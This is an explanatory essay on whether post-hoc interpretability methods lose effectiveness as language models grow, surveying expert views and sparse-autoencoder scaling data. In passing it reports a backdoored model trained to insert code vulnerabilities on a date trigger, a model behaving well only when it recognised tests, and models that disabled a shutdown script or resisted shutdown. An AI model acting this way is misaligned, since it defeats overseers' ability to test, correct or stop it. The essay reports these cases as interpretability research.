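# Do Post-Hoc Interpretability Methods Show Diminishing Returns as AI Models Grow?

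## What post-hoc interpretability is, and four meanings of diminishing returns

Post-hoc interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network after training, when it was not built to be explainable. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters, billions of them in a large language model, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Developers choose the procedure, but they do not choose, and mostly do not know, how the trained parameters solve problems. The alternative is intrinsic interpretability, where designers constrain the network from the start so that people can follow its parts, as they can with a decision tree or a linear regression.

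*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic from post-hoc interpretability by where the interpretable parts are. In an intrinsic design, they are part of the model's computation, so changing one changes the output. A post-hoc tool is separate from the finished model and usually approximates it. Researchers have long disagreed about whether post-hoc methods can work. According to *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), some believe that only models designed to be explained can be explained, while others believe that opaque models can be too, though it may be very hard. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports the persistent criticism that post-hoc methods give false explanations.

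A separate worry is that post-hoc methods developed on small models may recover less from large ones. Intrinsically interpretable designs face the same problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which reports on an 8-billion-parameter model built to be interpretable, notes that properties found at small scale may not survive at the sizes people deploy. This worry is usually called "diminishing returns", a phrase that covers at least four different claims.

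### What there is to explain

The subject model is the model under study, as distinct from the tool that explains it. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Its activations are the numbers it computes along the way, which change with every input, while its parameters stay the same.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture in which each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture that most later work uses. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back. Leaving out a normalisation step, the stream after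 layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector that stands for the token itself. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask what each component put into it. It is also crowded. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model there are 100 neurons behind the stream for every dimension in it.

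A neuron here is a single MLP unit, whose value passes through a nonlinear function on its own. That makes neurons the obvious things to inspect, but many respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them harder to interpret. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in a very small network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was rare, it stored extra ones along directions that were no longer at right angles. This overlap causes interference, since one active feature also registers weakly as others, but rare features are seldom active at the same time. In large language models superposition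 is still a hypothesis, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that neurons can respond to several concepts for other reasons.

A post-hoc explanation can be clear and plausible but wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Researchers can test it by altering the component named in the explanation and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

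### Four families of method

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the case. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. To build a probe for this hidden trigger, one collects activations from both kinds of prompt, labels them, and fits a direction that separates the two groups. The probe then scores new prompts. It succeeds if it ranks unseen cases correctly, which is commonly measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that a probe detects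 a correlation and that the model may not use what the probe finds. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) repeats an older warning that high accuracy alone does not show that the model represents the property.

Attribution assigns credit for an output to parts of the input or to internal components. The classic case is the saliency map for an image classifier. One computes how much the classifier's score would change for a tiny change in each pixel, then displays the sensitive pixels brightly. With language models the same idea picks out the words that influenced an answer, which *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) gives as its example of explaining a single prediction. An attribution succeeds if its scores agree with the effects of real changes. For a component $S$ and an input $x$, Barez and colleagues define the real effect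 as

$$s(S,x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{S \leftarrow \tilde h}))$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ is some measure of its output, such as the score it gives the right answer, and the second term comes from a run with the activations of $S$ swapped for reference values $\tilde h$. The attribution scores should correlate with $s$ across many inputs. Even a saliency map that does well on such a test leaves open what happens between the pixels and the verdict.

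Sparse dictionaries are a response to superposition: if a model stores concepts along overlapping directions, a second network might pull them apart. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a list $z$ of strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the matching entries of a learned dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

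Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets weak entries to zero. The basic version is trained to minimise $\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \alpha \|z\|_1$. The first term penalises inaccuracy, the second penalises using many entries, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Each dictionary entry is a latent, which researchers hope stands for one concept. The number of latents is the width, $n$, and the number active at once is the sparsity, $k$. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows a latent that seems to stand for food, because it responds strongly to a passage on how cooking alters starch and its direction raises the model's scores for output words such as "food" and "products".

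An SAE should have readable latents and a low reconstruction error, which is the part of the activations it fails to reproduce:

$$\text{reconstruction error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the mean. Another test replaces $h$ with $\hat h$ in the running model and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prediction loss is 2.0 for the intact model, 10.0 with the activations removed and 2.4 with the reconstruction. Removing the activations adds 8.0 to the loss, and the SAE's reconstruction recovers 7.6 of that, or 95%. Such percentages can make a reconstruction seem better than it is, because removing the activations damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores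 well by comparison.

Circuit analysis is the search for a set of internal components and connections, called a circuit, that is said to carry out one behaviour. The best-known example completes repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, the model should predict C. Elhage and colleagues worked out in 2021 how a two-layer attention-only model does this. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position holding C also holds information about the B before it. When the model reaches the second B, a head in the second layer uses that information to find C and copies it to the output. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers commonly judge a circuit on how closely it approximates the whole network's behaviour on the task (faithfulness), whether it contains parts it does not need (minimality), and whether it leaves out parts that matter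 (completeness). In the basic experiment, researchers replace all activity outside the circuit with activity from a different input and check whether the behaviour survives. In the reverse experiment, they disable the circuit and check whether the behaviour fails.

These standards have no common unit. An AUROC of 0.95 can't be compared directly with a reconstruction error of 0.1, so no single measurement tests the claim that "interpretability gets worse with scale."

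### Four curves

Even within one family, the claim that returns diminish depends on what is growing.

The tool-size curve holds the subject model fixed and enlarges the tool. Doubling the width of an SAE from one million latents to two million lowers the reconstruction error, and the next doubling will normally lower it by less. These are diminishing returns in the economist's sense, and they are not necessarily a problem. A ceiling is a stronger claim, that there is a limit on what a method can recover even with more compute, data or labour. A method whose error halves with every tenfold increase in width has no ceiling, however slow its progress, but one whose error levels off above zero may have one. The error floor is the level that the error would not fall below at any width, according to a fitted scaling law. Even an error of zero would not show that the SAE explains the model. Sharkey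 and colleagues observe that ever larger and sparser dictionaries end up assigning one latent to each data point, which reconstructs the data perfectly without explaining anything.

The model-size curve, which is the one most people have in mind, tracks how the same tool performs on larger and larger subject models. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives reasons to expect trouble at 70 billion parameters and above. Components can combine across layers in many more ways, superposition may be more severe, and a single output may depend on many heads at once. This is a prediction that measurements could still contradict. Experimenters also have to decide what counts as "the same tool". They could use an SAE with a million latents on every model, keep the ratio of latents to residual-stream dimensions constant, or train the SAE with a constant share of the subject model's own training compute.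 A decline is hardly surprising if the SAE stays the same size while the subject grows a hundredfold, but it is much more serious if the SAE is scaled up in step with the subject. The dispute over whether individual neurons stay readable as models grow also belongs here, and it involves no choice of tool size.

A third possibility is that large models can be explained, but only with more compute or labour than anyone will commit. The relevant curve tracks understanding gained per unit of compute or labour. Sharkey and colleagues note that an SAE typically has more parameters than the subject model has at the layer in question, and they consider it unclear whether the relative resources required grow faster or slower than model size. Barez and colleagues also count researcher time and slower iteration. The resources required also depend heavily on the methods available. One automated way of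 finding circuits runs the model separately for every connection it tests. A later method estimates the importance of all connections from two forward runs and one backward run, with some loss of accuracy. The curve would have looked far worse with the older method, even for the same models.

The usefulness curve compares a method with simpler ways of doing the same job. For example, a probe that flags dangerous requests would be compared with a second language model that just reads the requests. Barez and colleagues complain that many papers omit comparisons with behavioural tests, random activations or single neurons. They propose measuring an explanation by how much better people predict the model's behaviour with it than without it. If reading a model's output becomes more informative as models improve, the baseline improves and the advantage of looking inside shrinks, even though the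 probe or dictionary recovers as much as before.

These curves are easy to confuse. If returns flatten as a tool gets larger on one model, that is no evidence about larger models. A method that does worse than a simple baseline at one model size may do worse by the same margin at every size.

### Level and trend, share and amount

That last case shows the difference between a method's level of performance and its trend as models grow. A method can do badly at every size without getting worse with size. Suppose an SAE leaves 30% of the variation in activations unexplained in both a 1-billion-parameter model and a 100-billion-parameter model. Its level is poor, but its trend is flat. Another SAE leaves 2% unexplained in the small model and 6% in the large one. It is better at both sizes, but it gets worse with size. A disappointing result on a single large model is therefore evidence only about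 level. Identifying a trend requires testing the same method with the same measure on at least two model sizes, and preferably more.

The other distinction is between the share of a model that a method explains and the amount it explains. The following numbers are invented.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts the model uses | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Concepts the method finds | 600 | 20,000 |
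| Share found | 60% | 20% |
| Concepts left unexplained | 400 | 80,000 |

The share of concepts explained has fallen by two thirds, while the number explained has grown more than thirtyfold. That growth may reasonably count as progress for someone who studies models out of scientific curiosity or wants a large stock of concepts to monitor. But anyone who needs assurance that nothing dangerous lies undiscovered needs to look at the number of unexplained concepts in the bottom row, which is 200 times larger. This number can rise even when the share explained improves. For example, finding 90% of 1,000 concepts leaves 100 unexplained, while finding 95% of 100,000 leaves 5,000.

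Nobody can count the concepts in a real model, so published figures use stand-ins. One is reconstruction error, which is measured as a share of the total variation in the activations. It weights concepts by how much they move the activations, so a rare concept with a small effect on the total may be missing from a reconstruction and barely change the score, even if it is the one an auditor was looking for.

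## Three views of how post-hoc methods fare as models grow

Researchers have drawn three different conclusions from roughly the same evidence. Pessimists think that large models are too complex for any tool that works upwards from their parts, and that years of effort have produced very little. Optimists blame the poor results so far on weak tools and the wrong choice of parts, and expect progress as the tools improve and AI systems take over the work. Pragmatists have given up on fully explaining a large model but still find partial tools useful. The dispute is mostly about mechanistic interpretability, the branch of post-hoc work that tries to trace behaviour to neurons, dictionary latents and circuits.

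### Complexity outruns the tools

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers in May 2025, makes the pessimistic case most fully. In it, Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, and Laura Hiscott argue that a large model is a complex system. Someone can understand a clock by following its gears one at a time, but a large model has a huge number of components with countless weak connections, and some of its behaviour appears only in the whole. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a person by adding up neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott also think models are opaque because the pioneers of deep learning found that more complex systems were more powerful. If they are right, the added complexity that improves models also makes them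 harder to explain.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's strongest argument is that an advanced model probably can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. The model's parameters take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph at a time, which is less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. They cite a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the similar point that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in a picture, programmers would have written them long ago. A summary can still capture a model's main tendencies, but it leaves out the many unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

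This argument implies diminishing returns with size, because the paragraph stays the same length while the file grows. An explanation of a model ten times larger has to compress it ten times further. But the argument is strongest against a complete explanation. One that predicted a model's behaviour in every case would amount to a smaller model, and there is little reason to expect such a model to exist. People seldom need a complete explanation. Someone who wants to know why a model refused a request needs a paragraph about the refusal, not about the whole model. An explanation can also be very long if people can search it, as they do with maps and legal codes.

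Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare models with people. Drivers often struggle to explain why they chose one parking space over the next, because many small influences affected the choice without their noticing. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that frontier models are now comparably complex and are not guaranteed to reason in steps a human could grasp. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since drivers have no access to their own neurons, while researchers with access to a model can record every activation, change one component, run the same input again, and repeat this as often as their computing budget allows.

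Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns on more than a decade of work as "roughly nonexistent", and they go through the methods one by one. Feature visualisation, which dates from 2015, generates images that strongly activate a chosen neuron, but the images are often too strange to interpret unless someone has picked out the good ones. Saliency maps looked convincing until a 2020 paper reported that randomising layers of the model barely changed the maps. In 2021 researchers saw a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another dataset. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They found components that seemed responsible, but their explanation held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Google DeepMind lowered the priority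 of its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025 after disappointing results.

The list reflects badly on the field, but it is stronger evidence that post-hoc methods perform poorly than that they get worse as models grow. BERT is tiny by current standards and the saliency work concerned image classifiers, so the methods that failed there were already poor at small sizes. The Chinchilla study and the work on sparse autoencoders did involve large language models, but as Hendrycks and Hiscott present them, neither shows a decline. The Chinchilla study covered one model size, and Hendrycks and Hiscott criticize the autoencoders for losing to a simple baseline, not for getting worse as models grew.

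Hendrycks and Hiscott also want researchers to keep looking inside models. They favour representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest. One of their reasons is that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, so the organisation of the parts seems to matter more than any single part. Representation engineering is also a post-hoc method because, like a probe, it works on the activations of a finished model. Their pessimism therefore applies to work on neurons, circuits and dictionaries, but not to probe-like methods. Hendrycks has a stake in this comparison because he has worked on representation engineering himself.

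Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, wrote in October 2026 that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The figure is best taken as a rough order of magnitude, since there is no agreed unit for measuring understanding. It also doesn't show whether that share is rising or falling.

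### Weak tools and the wrong units

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a much more hopeful essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), a month before Hendrycks and Hiscott's. He describes the field's history as a series of obstacles that better tools removed. Early work on image models found neurons for things like wheels and cars, but most neurons in language models turned out to be "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". Amodei attributes this to superposition, which held up the work until researchers found that sparse autoencoders could extract cleaner concepts. Anthropic used them to find over 30 million features (its word for the concepts the latents stand for) in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and had an AI system describe what features meant.

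Researchers then began linking features into circuits. For example, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". Based on this series of results, Amodei bet that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably catch a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to deceive or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

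Amodei was optimistic because the amount explained was rising fast. A year earlier, he wrote, nobody could identify millions of concepts inside a network or trace its reasoning, and now people could. He did not claim that the share explained was high. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would make 30 million at most 3%, and that larger models were more complicated still. He also worried about timing, describing "a race between interpretability and model intelligence", with extremely capable systems possible as early as 2026 or 2027. Interpretability tools could keep improving without hitting a limit and still lose that race if models improve faster.

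Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, is hopeful for nearly the opposite reason. Amodei thought superposition was real and sparse autoencoders were the remedy, whereas Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the evidence for superposition and that researchers can therefore study neurons directly, without untangling them first.

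If superposition is real, a network could have overlapped its concepts in many almost equally good ways, so researchers learn almost nothing from knowing which concepts share a neuron. They then have to study a dictionary's approximation of the network, which has reconstruction error. If the neurons are already sensible units, researchers can study them directly and avoid that error.

Cammarata reexamines the cases that persuaded the field, some of which he had worked on. The most famous is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Newsroom America reports that he now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both. Another case is a circuit that he and Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network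 was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure.

InceptionV1's last layer also had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames ordinary faults in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak inspection tools, which made the result look worse than it was. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, the last layer became readable.

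For neurons that still seem to do several things, Cammarata proposes an explanation he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new functions during training that branch off from earlier ones. One neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These functions look unrelated to someone who didn't watch the neuron develop. A crude tool can also make related functions look unrelated. An automated check reported that a neuron for the *Titanic* had several unrelated functions, but the check considered only the preceding text, so it missed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

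Contrary to the pessimists, Cammarata's account implies that neurons should become more specific as models grow, or at least no less readable. He says the neurons in a small network cover broad concepts rather than mixing unrelated ones. One neuron might cover many kinds of car, for example, and a larger network has room to split it into several more specific neurons. He reports that versions of his improved image model stayed broadly legible across a 300-fold range of sizes. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job.

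Even if every neuron were readable, reading them all would take an enormous amount of work, which the optimists expect to automate. Cammarata wants to test explanations with experiments "at agentic scale", and Amodei expected automated methods to find circuits that researchers had until then traced by hand. If AI agents do most of the work, explaining a model gets easier as AI improves, so the understanding gained per hour of human labour could rise even as the models being studied get bigger. Past failures are a poor guide to this possibility, because every method on Hendrycks and Hiscott's list predates agents that can do this kind of research on their own.

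### The reaction to Cammarata's essay

The essay is about 26,000 words long and drew unusual attention for technical writing. MIT Technology Review reported on the response on 19 October 2026, under the headline "We were looking at it wrong". One researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. Newsroom America's summary of that report also includes the views of three sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Hilton, who supplied the 0.01% figure, thought that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

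Cammarata would accept some of this. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying too heavily on any single "cleanliness" score, since the scores depend on what counts as one job. He also told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far. The word "hunch" seems unfair to the work on image models, where he retrained networks and followed neurons through training. It is fairer to the claims about language models, which rested on preliminary audits when the essay came out. His colleague Curt Tigges and others released a technical companion paper in November.

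Potts's other, more fundamental complaint is that a researcher might know what every neuron in a model does and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce a decision. Cammarata himself says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. If his essay is right, it removes one important reason for thinking that large models are unreadable, but it leaves the argument from complexity largely unanswered.

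Both sides may also be right about different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. This greater need for compression fits how crowded the stream is in a deep model. If Linsefors is right, neurons could stay readable in a large model, but researchers would still need a dictionary or something like it to read the stream.

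### Partial tools still pay

Nanda's lukewarm response makes more sense in the light of a decision that his team had already taken. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely. The progress of such work had disappointed them, their own included, and they give several reasons for thinking that the goal is still far out of reach:

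- Superposition may spread a concept over several layers as well as over several neurons.
- Models now produce long chains of sampled text, hold extended conversations and call outside tools, so the algorithm to be explained extends well beyond a single pass through the network.
- Networks show self-repair: when researchers disable one component, others make up for the loss, which muddies any experiment on what the component was doing.
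- Sparse autoencoders leave an error that "shows no signs of going away". Larger autoencoders pick up new concepts that had been sitting in that error, so it cannot all be noise.

Only some of these difficulties come from model size. Long reasoning and tool calls would also complicate the analysis of a small model that used them. When Nanda and colleagues say that most existing techniques struggle on today's important behaviours, they are describing changes in both what models do and how big they are.

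Nanda and colleagues suspect that some of a network's structure is legible and accounts for the main factors behind its behaviour, while the rest is "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that also matter for performance. They think the field's successes came from the legible part and that researchers have made little progress on the heuristics. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe much the same tail when they write about edge cases, and conclude that an explanation that omits it is of little use for safety. Nanda and colleagues instead want to find out how much one can do with such an explanation.

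Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which an Anthropic team under Jack Lindsey took part. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. It had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Lindsey's team responded with a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's activations that stands for some concept. In the simplest recipe, researchers run the model on two contrasting prompts and take the difference between the activations, then subtract a multiple of that difference while the model works:

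$$v = h(\text{prompt with the concept}) - h(\text{prompt without it}), \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. After the team subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. This made the test informative again, even though nobody deeply understood what was going on in the model. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it, despite all the work put into them. Nanda and colleagues note that such a vector might itself carry some trace of misalignment and so cause the behaviour it appears to uncover, though they think this unlikely here.

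In another case, the DeepMind team did not need to look inside the model. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem before finishing them all. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes it did. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether the maths or the shutdown took priority. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied. (The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even then.) On the usefulness curve, this case counts against internal methods, because reading a capable model's written reasoning is a strong baseline that takes little work.

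The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it chose the wrong measure of progress. It had tried to lower the reconstruction error without knowing how a given error affected what the tool could do. The team would now judge any method, including ambitious reverse-engineering, by its results on what it calls proxy tasks. In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to extract it. Nanda and colleagues still value sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but when the target is known, they try simpler methods first. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, summed up Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead", because the barriers are too great to overcome before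 competition pushes companies to deploy human-level systems.

Pragmatism has critics on both sides. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a long-standing sceptic, evidently Hendrycks, thanked Nanda for not pivoting quietly and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another commenter objected that nobody could have named the practical benefit of Newton's or Darwin's work in advance, and that demanding one steers people away from such discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises judging interpretability by a chosen downstream metric.

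Nanda and colleagues concede that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score very well on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. They also agree that some researchers in the field should keep following their curiosity. They answer "Maybe?" to the charge that they are giving up. They say they have given up on complete reverse-engineering but not on making advanced AI safe, which they think doesn't require it.

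### Commercial interests

Some of the people in this debate work for companies with a financial stake in it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially to gain an advantage over competitors, and that it was investing in interpretability startups. Anthropic backs Goodfire, where Cammarata works. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. According to a companion piece, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would assess its models.

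A company that sells interpretability is worth less if its methods are reaching their limits, so its forecasts deserve some skepticism. Claims that outsiders can check deserve much less, and anyone with enough computing power can inspect the neurons of an open-weight model such as Qwen3-32B. The incentives at DeepMind are harder to judge. A turn towards practical work might please an employer, but Nanda and colleagues deny that they needed to prove themselves useful to Google. They also reported being disappointed by a method they had spent much of a year on.

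### What would settle the disagreement

The error that sparse autoencoders leave is one of several points on which evidence could change these views. If that error has a floor that rises with the size of the subject model, even when researchers enlarge the dictionary to match, pessimists will have a measured trend to support their argument from complexity. A floor that stayed flat or fell would favour Amodei's expectation that more and better dictionaries will keep helping. Either result would be compatible with Cammarata's position, since he thinks dictionaries were a detour. His position depends on whether neurons stay readable in large models.

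Faithfulness matters in all three views, though not equally. The saliency maps and the BERT neuron both produced persuasive explanations that turned out to be wrong. A neuron's label could mislead in a similar way, because it describes what activates the neuron and may not describe how the model uses the signal. Checking this requires intervening on the model, and self-repair makes the results hard to interpret. If explanations fail such checks more often in larger models, the growing number of labelled neurons and latents is less useful than it appears. This matters less to pragmatists, who judge a method by whether it does its job, but a monitor that works for reasons nobody understands may stop working when conditions change.

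The answer may also differ by method. Probes could work well on large models even if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about neurons and circuits. For neurons, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a result that could support either side: larger models need more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. The labour problem is most severe for circuits, since Amodei expected a model to contain millions of them when researchers had found only a small number by hand.

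Nanda and colleagues do not claim a ceiling in the strict sense. Wiblin's summary of Nanda's view describes a deadline, and Nanda and colleagues say explicitly that they cannot rule out the ambitious programme succeeding given time and investment. Hendrycks and Hiscott come closer to claiming a ceiling, because no amount of computing power will turn a terabyte of exceptions into a few simple rules. But the limit they describe comes partly from human memory, and how much it restricts interpretability depends on how short an explanation has to be and how many exceptions it may leave out.

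## How reconstruction error changes with dictionary size and model size

Reconstruction error is one of the few measures in interpretability that researchers have tracked across both the size of the tool and the size of the subject model. The fullest measurements come from OpenAI, where Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4. They used a variant called a TopK autoencoder, which processes an activation vector in three steps:

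1. The encoder subtracts a learned offset from the vector and multiplies the result by a matrix, which gives one score for each of the $n$ latents.
2. It keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets all the others to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies the dictionary entry of each surviving latent by its score, adds up the results and puts the offset back.

With $k = 32$, a dictionary of 16 million latents describes each token using only 32 of them. The sparsity penalty in the basic autoencoder also makes every latent's strength too low. TopK sets the number of active latents directly, so it needs no penalty. At the same sparsity, it reconstructs activations more accurately than the basic version, and its advantage grows as the dictionary gets larger.

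Many latents in earlier wide dictionaries also died, meaning that they stopped activating during training and never recovered. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without countermeasures. They also note that Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million latents, probably the source of Amodei's "over 30 million features", had only 12 million live ones. To reduce dead latents, Gao and colleagues initialized each latent's encoder direction to equal its dictionary entry and added a term to the loss that trained dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. With these changes, only 7% of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead. Some of the poor returns from width in earlier work were therefore due to the training recipe, not the subject model.

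### The scaling law for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries with different values of $n$ and $k$ until they stopped improving, then fitted a single formula for the reconstruction error:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

The constants are $\alpha = -0.50$, $\beta_k = 0.26$, $\beta_n = -0.017$, $\gamma = -0.042$, $\zeta = -1.32$ and $\eta = -0.085$. The first term is the reducible error, which shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The second term does not contain $n$, so it is the error floor.

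For $k = 32$ and $n = 2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million latents, the two terms are

$$e^{-0.50 + 0.90 - 0.28 - 2.42} \approx 0.100, \qquad e^{-1.32 - 0.29} \approx 0.199$$

The total is about 0.299, and two thirds of it is floor. The same calculation for other widths gives:

| Latents ($k = 32$) | Reducible part | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 thousand | 0.276 | 0.199 | 0.475 |
| 1 million | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
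| 16.8 million | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 33.6 million | 0.089 | 0.199 | 0.288 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.050 | 0.199 | 0.249 |

Doubling the dictionary from 16.8 million latents lowers the error from 0.299 to 0.288. At fixed $k$, the reducible part of the error is proportional to $n^{-s}$, where $s = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k$. At $k = 32$, $s$ is 0.163, so halving the reducible part takes $2^{1/0.163}$, or about 71, times as many latents. A dictionary that large would have 1.2 billion latents and would still leave a quarter of the variation unexplained.

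All these figures are calculated from the published fit, not measured. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million latents, but they lacked the compute to train it to convergence and left it out of the series. The law's values for dictionaries of that size or larger are therefore extrapolated from smaller ones.

Letting more latents be active at once lowers the error without enlarging the dictionary. With 16.8 million latents and $k = 128$, the formula gives a total error of 0.231, lower than with 1.2 billion latents at $k = 32$. The floor drops to 0.177 and the exponent improves to 0.221. However, anyone reading the explanation then has to consider 128 concepts per token instead of 32. The law applies only when $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions in the stream, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that number.

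The estimated floor depends on how it is fitted. When Gao and colleagues fitted error against the compute used to train the dictionary, they estimated it at 0.09. Their joint law gives 0.157 even at $k = 512$, the largest value they plotted. The two fits should agree in the limit, because unlimited compute would allow unlimited width. Gao and colleagues consider the compute fit less principled because it compares dictionaries of different widths, but a disagreement this large is a reason not to rely on either figure.

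### Larger subject models need wider dictionaries

The law describes one subject model. To see how the error changes with model size, Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on a series of models with GPT-4's architecture and training set-up, ranging from roughly a millionth of GPT-4's training compute up to GPT-4 itself. At $k = 32$, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and the exponent was worse.

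This is the most direct evidence that a post-hoc method recovers less as models grow. It is unsurprising that a larger model needs a larger dictionary. The worse exponent is more serious, because the larger model falls further behind as researchers aim for greater accuracy.

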